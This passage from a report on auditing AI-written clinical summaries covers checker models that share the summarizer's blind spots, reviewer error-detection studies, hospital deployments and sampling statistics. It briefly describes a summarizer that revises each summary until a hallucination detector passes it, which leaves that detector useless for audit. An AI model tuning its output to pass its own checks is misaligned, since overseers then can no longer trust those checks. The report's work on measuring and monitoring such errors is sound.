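If the model that checks a summary is similar to the one that wrote it, both may make the same errors. Suppose a model reports pNX as pN0 in 10 summaries out of 100. A checker that makes the same error would miss all 10, while an unrelated checker that caught 80% of them would miss 2.

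Zhang and colleagues took this risk when they used one DeepSeek model to check summaries by another. The problem can also affect the answers used to test a checker. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label most of the errors in their documents and GPT-5-mini look for them, so a mistake both models made would have counted as a success. To measure the possible effect, they added errors to GPT-5's labels that matched GPT-5-mini's mistakes. The share of documents with a missed unsupported sentence rose above the 15% limit in three collections and reached 27% in one of them.

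Two clinicians also reviewed 46 documents. The software had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that they considered unsupported, so its flags did not simply reflect agreement with a related model. The results for omissions were less clear because the clinicians disagreed about what was important. For summaries of consultations, the software missed an average of 7% of the omissions according to one clinician and 21% according to the other.

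A checker is also less useful for an audit if the summarizer has already used it to correct the summary. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, a model revises each summary until the detector finds no more problems or the model reaches a revision limit. Running the same detector again on a summary it passed would reveal little, because it has already missed any errors that remain.

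A checker from a different developer should reduce the overlap, but won't remove it if both models learned from similar text. Setting the cutoff with errors that clinicians have labelled is safer. The method that Bedi and colleagues use for omissions needs at least 19 labelled documents at their settings, and with more documents it has to flag fewer sentences.

### What to record

Bedi and colleagues didn't log whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so they can't tell whether a clinician who left a flagged sentence unchanged had disagreed with the flag or overlooked it. Logging these responses would have settled this with almost no extra work.

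A tool that lets the reviewer edit a summary in place has to save a copy of the original first, or correcting an error will erase the record of it. For *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of test questions about hospital records, medical experts read the questions beside the source notes on one screen and entered their revisions in a separate spreadsheet. This preserves the original but takes more typing. Software could instead save both versions and compare them with a difference checker, which works well here because most of the words are unchanged.

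The table is an invented record of one error in a summary of a prostate cancer report that says "No lymph nodes submitted (pNX)".

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited output | "The lymph nodes contain no cancer." | Someone else can review the summary again |
| Edit | "No lymph nodes were examined." | Readers can judge whether the correction was right |
| Error type | Unsupported addition | The team can count errors by type and reclassify them later |
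| Severity | Major: false reassurance about spread | Serious errors don't get lost among trivial ones |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 2, pathologist | The team can compare strict and lenient reviewers |
| Time spent | 2 minutes 10 seconds | The team can plan its workload and notice implausibly quick approvals |
| Model version | Exact release, with the prompt and settings | An error rate applies only to the version that produced it |

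The record should also include any flags on the screen and the source text the reviewer saw, because a scanned page and its converted text can differ. Summaries the reviewer approved without changes need an entry too. Otherwise nobody can tell them apart from summaries no one opened, and the team can't calculate an error rate.

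## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors

Even a complete audit record can't show whether a summary with no recorded errors is accurate or the reviewer missed an error. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need another way of knowing which errors were there. Experiments of this kind have produced very different results. In one, the best of six pathologists found 95% of the errors in a set of tumour reports. In another, junior clinicians found 16% of the false statements in text from GPT-4o.

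### Planted errors and second reviews

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. The most direct way to measure it is to plant a known number of errors in accurate summaries and mix those summaries with the rest before the reviewer starts. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, although with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

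The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than real ones. For example, an automated checker in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion study to Fox and colleagues' audit, scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed but 0.827 on errors from *MEDEC* (2024), a test collection of clinical notes with errors curated by physicians. A pathology team could make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes from earlier audits, such as a swap of two specimens or pNX rewritten as "no cancer in the lymph nodes". To plant an omission, the team could delete the sentence about a positive margin and adjust the text around it so that no gap shows.

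Alternatively, a second reviewer can read the same summaries without seeing the first reviewer's list. Any real error that only the second reviewer finds is one the first missed. This method measures sensitivity to errors the model actually made, but it does not detect errors that both reviewers miss, as with the two trainees in the Claude 3 Opus study.

The number of omissions that a second review finds also depends on how the review is done. Lin and colleagues used their software to list the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged all 250. Both clinicians accepted 71 as important omissions, or 2.84 per summary. When a system built on GPT-5-mini chose the candidates, both accepted only 17.

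In the review of 147 chart summaries mentioned earlier, clinicians flagged only about 0.3 omissions per summary. Differences in the summaries and standards could explain much of this ninefold gap, and clinicians may accept a suggested omission that they wouldn't have thought important on their own. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if people overlook many omissions until they are pointed out.

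Sensitivity also depends on which errors the team accepts as real. Of the 250 candidate omissions in Lin and colleagues' study, both clinicians accepted 71, and at least one accepted 141. An earlier reviewer who had listed 60 of those 71 and no others would have a sensitivity of 85% if both clinicians must accept an omission, but 43% if one is enough.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

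*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October medRxiv preprint, reports a trial that tested reviewers during ordinary care on errors a language model had made itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from a standard template. For the other, an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician checked. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

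Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The errors left after review seem to have been fairly harmless, since the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential. But 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out rarer and worse errors. If one document in 50 had a serious error after review, a sample of 58 would still have about a 31% chance of containing none.

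The trial didn't establish why clinicians caught invented symptoms but missed wrongly expanded abbreviations. A likely explanation is that an invented symptom conflicts with what the clinician remembers about the child, whereas a wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation that is in the chart. The clinician already knows what the abbreviation means and may read the expected phrase instead of the one on the page.

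Pathology reports contain many abbreviations, and a reviewer could miss it when a model expands one incorrectly. In a report on a lung biopsy, "SCC" usually stands for squamous cell carcinoma. A model could expand it to small cell carcinoma, a different lung cancer that needs different treatment. A reviewer who searched the report for the source of the phrase would find "SCC" in the right place and might not notice the error.

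Claude 3 Opus made the same kind of error when it read pNX as pN0. The term was in the report, but the model misinterpreted it.

An auditor of pathology summaries may also catch fewer unsupported additions than the clinicians in the trial did. The clinicians could compare the draft with their memory of the visit, while an auditor has usually never seen the case and has to look up each statement in the report.

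When reviewers notice some types of error more often than others, this also distorts an audit's count of each type. The model in the trial made 22 additions and 22 wrong expansions, but the clinicians corrected 18 of the additions and 6 of the wrong expansions, so counting only their corrections would make additions look three times as common. The same may have happened in Song and colleagues' audit. The student corrected four misread medical phrases, but noticing such errors takes medical knowledge, so the true number could well be higher.

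For the same reason, a single figure for a reviewer's sensitivity can mislead. A reviewer who catches additions and wrong expansions at the rates in the trial would find about 71% of the errors in a batch with 40 additions and 10 wrong expansions, but only about 38% in a batch with 10 additions and 40 wrong expansions.

### Simulated reviews of AI-written text

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which gives auditors no reason to assume that the errors a reviewer misses are mostly trivial.

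The 15.8% is probably too low as an estimate for checks of pathology summaries. Ashoo divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps: confirming that the cited sources contain what the model claims, judging whether the model interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Ashoo considers only the first step straightforward. Checking a summary against a single report consists mostly of that step, although explanations written for patients also require the second. The 15.8% also came from junior participants, and more experienced clinicians might have found more.

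Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, reports that the physicians missed an average of two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician addressed all four, but 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

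The errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it adequately, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). That is 7 to 9 physicians per draft, so at least four others must have edited each draft without adequately fixing its error. An edit shows that someone opened the draft, but they may only have polished its tone. The next section covers hospitals' use of edit counts as a measure.

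### Flawed advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that this bias is stronger when people are short of time or have a heavy workload. Clinicians often use AI tools for those reasons.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested whether training protects doctors against over-reliance on automated advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate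 errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group given unmodified advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice on three of the six cases. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases and the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, first-choice accuracy was nearly 29 percentage points lower on the cases with flawed advice.

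All 44 physicians in the trial had taken the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial doesn't support Ashoo's claim that training made no difference to automation bias. There was also no group without AI advice, so some of the lower score may reflect the lack of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

The physicians were also diagnosing patients rather than checking summaries, and they had no document that contained the answer. A reviewer of a pathology summary can settle most questions by reading the source report.

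A similar bias could still affect the reviewer. Someone who reads "margins clear" in the summary first may expect to find clear margins in the report, take a sentence about one clear margin as confirmation, and overlook another margin that is positive. Reading the report first and listing its main findings should reduce this risk, although none of these experiments tested that order.

### Pathologists and 700 tumour reports

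The pathology evidence comes from *Harnessing GPT-4 for automated error detection in pathology reports* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used 700 reports on malignant tumours from four hospitals. A senior pathologist planted 400 errors in 350 of the reports, then GPT-4 and six pathologists looked for the errors. The six were two senior pathologists, two attending pathologists (fully trained but less senior) and two residents still in training.

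The top senior pathologist found 382 of the 400 errors (95%), and GPT-4 found 350 (88%). The 95% is the best result among the six and shouldn't be taken as typical of pathologists. GPT-4's false-alarm rate was 2.3%, against 0.3% for the best-performing senior pathologist. The fastest pathologist averaged 66 seconds per report, or nearly 13 hours for all 700, while GPT-4 took 4 seconds per report.

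A radiology study with a similar design suggests how much seniority affects error detection. The researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports, according to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and GPT-4 found 82.7%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* gives the detection rate as 80.0% for both attending radiologists and residents. The fastest radiologist took about 25 seconds per report.

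All these reviewers were proofreading reports. A proofreader can find a mistake because it clashes with something else on the page or with medical knowledge. If a report's heading says "left breast" and its diagnosis says "right breast", a careful reader can see that one of them is wrong. But when a summary says "right breast" throughout and the source report says "left", even an expert can find the error only by comparing the two.

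Reviewers who have the source report can catch some errors more easily than proofreaders, who can't tell that a plausible tumour size is wrong. Summaries also have far more omissions, because they are meant to leave things out.

The planted errors may also have been the kind a pathologist expects. Yang and colleagues' senior pathologist designed them to resemble mistakes in real, human-written reports, and a language model can make quite different ones. For these reasons, the 95% shows that a good pathologist can proofread very well, but it is weak evidence of how many of a model's errors the same pathologist would find in a summary.

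### Do the experiments exaggerate the problem?

Participants in a simulation know that no patient will be harmed, so some may not try very hard. This objection applies to Biro and colleagues' study and to the one with junior clinicians, but the paediatric trial took place in a working hospital, and clinicians there still left 16 of 22 wrong expansions uncorrected. They may have noticed more than the 27% they corrected and left some because they seemed unimportant. Instructing auditors to record every error would at least show which ones they noticed.

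Inexperience explains only part of the results. In the radiology study, senior readers found about nine percentage points more errors than less senior ones. The doctors who missed two thirds of the erroneous messages were practising physicians. Experience probably helps most with errors that conflict with medical knowledge, such as a stage that doesn't exist for that cancer. It should help less when a summary changes 14 lymph nodes to 12, because both numbers are plausible.

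Access to the source seems to matter more, at least for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewed notes without the source and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. In the trial of flagged errors described in the previous section, clinicians who had the source text but no flags caught only about half of the omissions. The two studies used different texts and errors, so the difference is only suggestive.

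The experiments also had unusually high error rates. Half of Yang and colleagues' reports contained a mistake, as did 4 of the 18 drafts in Biro and colleagues' study. False statements can be much rarer in practice. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* includes a 2026 evaluation that found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and omissions in 25.

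This difference probably means the experiments overestimate how often reviewers would notice errors in practice. According to AHRQ, people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and may become less vigilant as errors become rarer. A reviewer who has approved 49 accurate summaries in a row may only skim the fiftieth, while one who finds something wrong in every second report has good reason to keep looking. The effect should be weaker for omissions, which were common even in Gemini's summaries.

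On the other hand, an auditor whose only task is to find errors should do better than a doctor who is trying to discharge a patient or clear an inbox. None of these experiments planted errors in model-written summaries of pathology reports and gave reviewers time to compare each summary with its report. Until an experiment does, a team that audits such summaries can't be very confident that another study's sensitivity applies to its own reviewers. It would have to plant errors in its own audit to measure what share its reviewers catch. It could then adjust its estimate of the summaries' error rate for the errors the reviewers missed, as a later section explains.

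### Errors that reviewers catch and miss

The table lists the main results from highest to lowest.

| Study | Errors | Reviewers | Share found or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planted in tumour reports | Best of six pathologists | 95% |
| Radiology study | Planted in radiology reports | Senior radiologists | 89% |
| Paediatric trial | Unsupported additions by the model | Emergency department clinicians | 82% |
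| Radiology study | Planted in radiology reports | Attending radiologists and residents | 80% |
| Trial of flagged errors | Omissions from clinical summaries | Clinicians without flags | 50% |
| Biro and colleagues | Inaccuracies and omissions in draft messages | Primary care physicians | 33% |
| Paediatric trial | Wrong expansions of abbreviations | Emergency department clinicians | 27% |
| Study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Planted omissions | Physicians without the source | 25–33% |
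| *npj Digital Medicine* study | False statements in medical information | Junior clinicians | 16% |

Reviewers are best at catching errors that look wrong on the page. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic medical note-taking, cites a study of notes written by speech-recognition software, in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Software that mishears a word often produces a phrase that makes no sense, which readers notice, but language models' errors rarely stand out in this way.

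Unsupported additions can also be fairly easy to catch, at least for someone who knows the patient. Errors also seem easier to notice when the wording is regular. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared two doctors with several models on clinical notes containing errors. Both the doctors and the models did best on errors in diagnoses, treatments and drugs, probably because notes describe these in fairly standard phrases.

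*For the record* points out that omissions are among the hardest errors to find, since the reader has to notice that something is absent. Wrong expansions are also hard to find because the reviewer sees a term that seems to match the source.

Reviewers can find it hard to agree on whether a report has reversed a negative or misstated a change over time. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists judged 50 suspected errors of each type that a language model had flagged in real reports.

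| Type of suspected error | Confirmed by both | Confirmed by one | Confirmed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription mistake | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Left and right confused | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Altered key detail ("interval change") | 15 | 31 | 4 |
| Negative wrongly used or left out | 12 | 19 | 19 |

These figures measure how often radiologists confirmed an error that software had flagged, which is easier than finding one unaided. Many of the rejected flags may have been false alarms. But the radiologists disagreed with each other on 19 of the 50 suspected negation errors and 31 of the 50 altered details, compared with only 6 of the suspected transcription mistakes. In a pathology audit, almost all reviewers would probably agree about a typing error, but one pathologist could call a changed detail about a margin an error while another considers it acceptable wording.

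Some models are better than people at finding errors that are hard to see. On MEDEC, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview found a substantially larger share of every type of error than either of two doctors. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, GPT-4 was also more sensitive than human readers to factual errors in those reports, but it raised false alarms and couldn't distinguish which findings were clinically important. Using a model as the second reviewer would therefore catch some errors the first reviewer missed, at little cost, provided that a person then checked the errors it flagged.

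## Review of summaries in hospital use

Some hospitals now routinely use language models to draft summaries, and a clinician usually has to check each draft before it becomes part of the patient's record. Nearly all the published evidence concerns discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor, and summaries of the wider medical record. No hospital appears to have published results from regular monitoring of AI-written summaries of pathology reports.

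### How close pathology tools are to use

The pathology app that Northwestern University described was still in development in April 2026. The team was building it on Llama 3.1, one of the two models that performed best in its study.

Duke Health has given patients simplified pathology reports since July 2025, according to Duke Pathology's *New Patient-Friendly Pathology Reports Transform Patients’ Access to Information*. Duke calls the software AI-powered, but board-certified experts created the explanations and diagrams. An expert can check a fixed explanation of "margin" once, but a language model may word the explanation differently for every patient.

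Stanford Health Care has tried a tool that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to explain laboratory results in plain language. Clinicians can edit each explanation before sharing it, according to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists.

Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine ended a related pilot after accuracy levelled off near 80%. The hospital system had been testing AI for its cancer registry, where staff extract details such as cancer stage from patients' records.

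Summaries of the wider record can also include pathology findings, but sometimes only second-hand. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool at UC San Diego Health that used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarize discharge summaries, emergency notes and clinic notes, but not pathology reports. A tumour's stage could therefore appear in the summary only if a doctor had mentioned it in one of those notes. An auditor would have to check the stage against the pathology report, because the doctor might have copied it wrongly.

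### Errors in drafts before anyone corrects them

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the health record, across a seven-hospital system. The tool had a hallucination rate of 11.79%, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

That figure comes from an automated detector, which split 671 summaries into 40,452 small pieces of content and flagged 11.79% of the pieces as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector was validated against physicians' judgements on only five summaries, with 295 pieces, and the physicians disagreed with it on nine of them. If that pattern held for the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms, and about 15% if all nine were hallucinations the detector had missed.

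Yesil Science describes the flagged pieces as "fabricated", but some may be misstatements rather than inventions.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This isn't necessarily a fault, since hospital records are repetitive. But a reviewer who checks a summary only against the notes the tool used can't tell whether it left out information from the other notes. For a cancer patient, one of those unused notes might record a change in the diagnosis.

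The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% had the same meaning. A clinician's approval therefore applies only to the saved text, and a colleague who generates the summary again may get a version that nobody has checked.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) reports a smaller study at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, in which people compared 11 randomly selected drafts with the patients' records. Nine of the drafts had at least one error. Together they had 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major by a definition close to Asgari and colleagues', and one omission, also major.

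Twelve of the hallucinations were contextual errors, typically an old measurement presented as current. Another six were fabrications, such as a condition the patient didn't have, and five of those were major.

The single omission is probably an undercount, because the two reviewers started from the statements in the drafts and not from the record.

The hospital required therapists to correct every draft before finalizing it. The median time to produce a summary, including corrections, still fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nakano and Imura didn't audit the finished summaries, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. The therapists may have corrected the drafts efficiently or read them too quickly.

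### What doctors' approval measures

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026), a team at Imperial College London asked resident doctors whether they would sign each of nine summaries written by GPT-4. The doctors said they would sign three as written and five with minor changes, and they rejected one.

Yet they rated the account of the hospital stay as accurate in only seven of the nine summaries. So a doctor was willing to sign at least one summary with an inaccurate account, although the doctor may have included the correction among the minor changes.

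The approval rate also depends on which answers the doctors can choose from. In the first round of development, they could answer only yes or no, and they rejected 47% of the summaries. Before the second round, the researchers revised the prompt, removed some less useful notes from the input and added the answer "yes, with minor changes". Rejections fell to 18%, but the share of summaries the doctors would sign unchanged rose only from 53% to 54%. If both kinds of yes are counted as approval, the rate rose from 53% to 82%.

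A larger Imperial study, apparently the one published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, covered 1,294 hospital stays. Half had a summary by GPT-4o-mini and half had the original by a clinician. Twelve doctors judged the summaries without knowing which were written by AI. The doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. They also rated the AI summaries as less likely to contain harmful errors or gaps.

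In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, again without knowing who had written each one. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness but did not differ significantly in correctness. The two hospitals used different tools and asked different questions, so both results could be right.

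### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can easily measure how much clinicians edit its drafts. A low edit rate could mean that the drafts are good or that clinicians aren't checking them carefully.

*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health. Residents edited the AI-written summaries less than the physician-written ones. The AI summaries were at least as complete, concise and cohesive after editing, but they contained more confabulations (invented statements). *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the findings raised concerns about doctors trusting polished AI text too readily. The residents also worked under artificial time limits, which may have affected how carefully they checked.

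Two hospitals can have the same edit rate but very different results. In an invented example, each hospital produces 100 summaries of pathology reports, and clinicians at each one edit 10, always to correct an error.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 10 | 40 |
| Drafts corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Summaries signed with an error | 0 | 30 |
| Edit rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of faulty drafts corrected | 100% | 25% |

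An auditor can tell the hospitals apart only by comparing the unedited draft, the signed summary and the source report. Suppose the source report records pNX.

| Draft | Signed summary | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| pNX | pNX | The draft was right |
| pN0 | pNX | The clinician corrected the model's error |
| pN0 | pN0 | The clinician missed the model's error |
| pNX | pN0 | The clinician introduced an error |

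The auditor needs the source report to judge whether the clinician was right to change pN0 to pNX, and the draft to tell whether the model or the clinician made the errors that remain. The auditor can also miss errors, so the audit works best if someone other than the signing clinician does it.

The amount of text clinicians change is a poor measure of how serious the errors were. Correcting pN0 to pNX changes one character, while rewriting an accurate paragraph for style may change fifty words.

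Edit rates can also leave out drafts that clinicians never used. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, a tool called MedAgentBrief, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote draft summaries overnight and emailed them to doctors on one ward, who could use, edit or ignore them. The doctors used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates. An edit rate for those discharges would exclude the other 43%. Some of the worst drafts may be in that group, although a doctor who had already written a summary could also have ignored a good draft.

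### User ratings and incident reports

Users can be badly wrong even about their own work. More than 65% of the clinicians surveyed in the Stanford pilot thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget. The measured saving was about three minutes at most and was not statistically significant. Their impressions of accuracy may be even less reliable, because a doctor who misses an error has no reason to lower the rating.

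Clinicians can find a tool easy to use without trusting its output. In Bodanki and colleagues' survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

Incident reports have a similar weakness, since someone has to notice an error and take the trouble to report it. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that doctors at a European university hospital used for summaries, among other tasks. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 people used it over five months. The volume of feedback fell compared with the pilot. Yuksel attributes this to routine use, but a hospital that counted only complaints might have concluded that the tool had improved. Yuksel recommends automated monitoring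 in addition to user feedback.

Written comments are more useful for identifying kinds of error. In *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues used a language model to sort clinicians' comments on a summary tool into themes that the hospital could count. The counts reflect what clinicians chose to mention, so they can't provide an error rate.

Software can also grade the summaries directly. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded. Such a system could check far more summaries than people have time to read, but it may learn to overlook errors that the clinicians missed.

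A hospital has to start its review again when the tool changes, whatever measures it uses. According to Stanford University (2026), Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in routine use for six months after the pilot and turned it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its record-system supplier. Other changes can be harder to see. The investigators in the Kyoto study had no access to the model version behind the supplier's service, so an update could have altered the error rate without their knowing why.

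### Who is responsible

The US Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, said in 2024 that physicians are accountable for their use of AI. For a discharge summary, the accountable physician is usually the doctor who signs it. Responsibility for a pathology summary is less obvious, because the pathologist signs the source report but an oncologist may generate the summary later without the pathologist seeing it. The oncologist would then seem to be accountable for relying on it. A hospital can avoid doubt by naming who must check each kind of summary.

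Regulators may also treat the software as a medical device. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, uses a discharge-summary tool from NHS England as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. The classification of such tools may not be settled. iatroX's *AI Discharge Summaries*, a company blog post, cites a March 2026 news report of doctors' safety concerns about an AI discharge-summary tool and of discussions with the UK medicines and devices regulator about classification.

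Hospital review does not cover a patient who pastes a pathology report into a chatbot at home. *The Pathologist* points out that such use is outside the governance of pathology departments, health systems and professional societies. No clinician signs the explanation, and the hospital has no copy to audit.

### Is a clinician's signature enough?

There is a good case for requiring a signature. Unlike a sampled audit, a signature requirement puts every summary in front of someone who can correct it and gives that person a professional reason to read carefully. Nine of the 11 Kyoto drafts contained errors, so releasing such summaries without any check would be reckless.

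Clinicians who are accountable for a summary may still lack the time or knowledge to check it. In the paediatric trial that Yesil describes, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions before signing but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A general practitioner might carefully compare a pathology summary that gives pN0 with a report that gives pNX and not know that the difference matters.

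The larger Imperial study also suggests that a clinician's signature is a weak guarantee of a summary's quality, even without AI. The clinician-written summaries came from real hospital stays, so a clinician had presumably already approved them, but the reviewing doctors would have wanted more than minor changes to about 30% of them.

The person who signs may not know the patient well either. One Stanford doctor found the AI drafts especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. In one draft, she noticed a patient's anaemia, which the next doctor needed to know about. But a doctor who hardly knows a patient can't rely on memory to spot an invented diagnosis.

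An individual clinician will struggle to notice a pattern of errors. If a model misreads pNX in one summary out of 50, a surgeon who reads two summaries a week may see the error about twice a year. The hospital can review all its summaries, and it also chooses the tool and influences how much time clinicians have to check. It therefore still needs to monitor the tool, even if the physician is held accountable.

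*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan whose developers decided that human review wasn't enough for some information. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly, but kept using it to summarize narrative text, where it seemed more reliable.

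A pathology tool could copy the stage, margins and lymph node counts from the report's synoptic section and use the model only for the surrounding explanation. The clinician would still have to check for an addendum that changed one of those results, but the model could not change pNX to pN0 in the copied fields.

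## What a random sample of reviewed summaries can establish

Most hospitals can't pay people to compare every summary with its source report, so they have to judge thousands of summaries from the few that someone reads. If a team draws those few at random, it can calculate how far the error rate in the sample is likely to be from the rate in the whole collection. A small sample gives a rough but useful estimate of how often common errors occur. Serious errors, however, can be so rare that a small sample usually contains none.

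### A range around 60%

Song and colleagues' reviewer corrected 24 of 40 summaries. The best estimate of the correction rate for all 7,982 is therefore 60%, but another sample of 40 would probably have given a different figure. If the true rate is p, the rate in random samples of n summaries varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples have a rate within 1.96 standard deviations of p.

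The Wilson interval reverses this reasoning. It contains every value of p that would put the observed 60% within that distance:

|0.6 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

For x faulty summaries out of n, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, solving for p gives these two limits:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

With 24 out of 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, or roughly 3,600 to 5,900 of the 7,982 summaries. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from repeated random samples would contain the true rate.

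The range is wider for the model's factual errors alone, which affected between 14 and 24 of the 40 summaries. It runs from 22%, the lower end of the interval for 14, to 74%, the upper end of the interval for 24. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample may limit how far their result applies.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 24 out of 40 it gives nearly the same answer, but it works badly for rare errors. If one summary in 40 is faulty, the lower limit is below zero. If none is faulty, the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, wrongly implying that the other 7,942 summaries must be clean too. Brown, Cai and DasGupta found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that a larger sample doesn't reliably fix this problem. When the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 but only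 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

A random sample of 40 summaries estimates the error rate about as precisely for a collection of 800,000 as for one of 8,000, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to choose a sample size. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) reports that some pathology departments have a second pathologist review up to 10% of their cases, but it found no consistent evidence for any particular percentage. A 10% sample of 400 summaries is 40, which leaves a wide range of possible error rates, while a 10% sample of 10,000 is 1,000, which may be more than the hospital needs.

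### When the sample contains no serious error

Nobody rated the 40 summaries for harm, but suppose a pathologist had done so and found no serious errors. A hospital could easily get such a result from its own spot check.

If a share p of all summaries has a serious error, one random summary is free of serious errors with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

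(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

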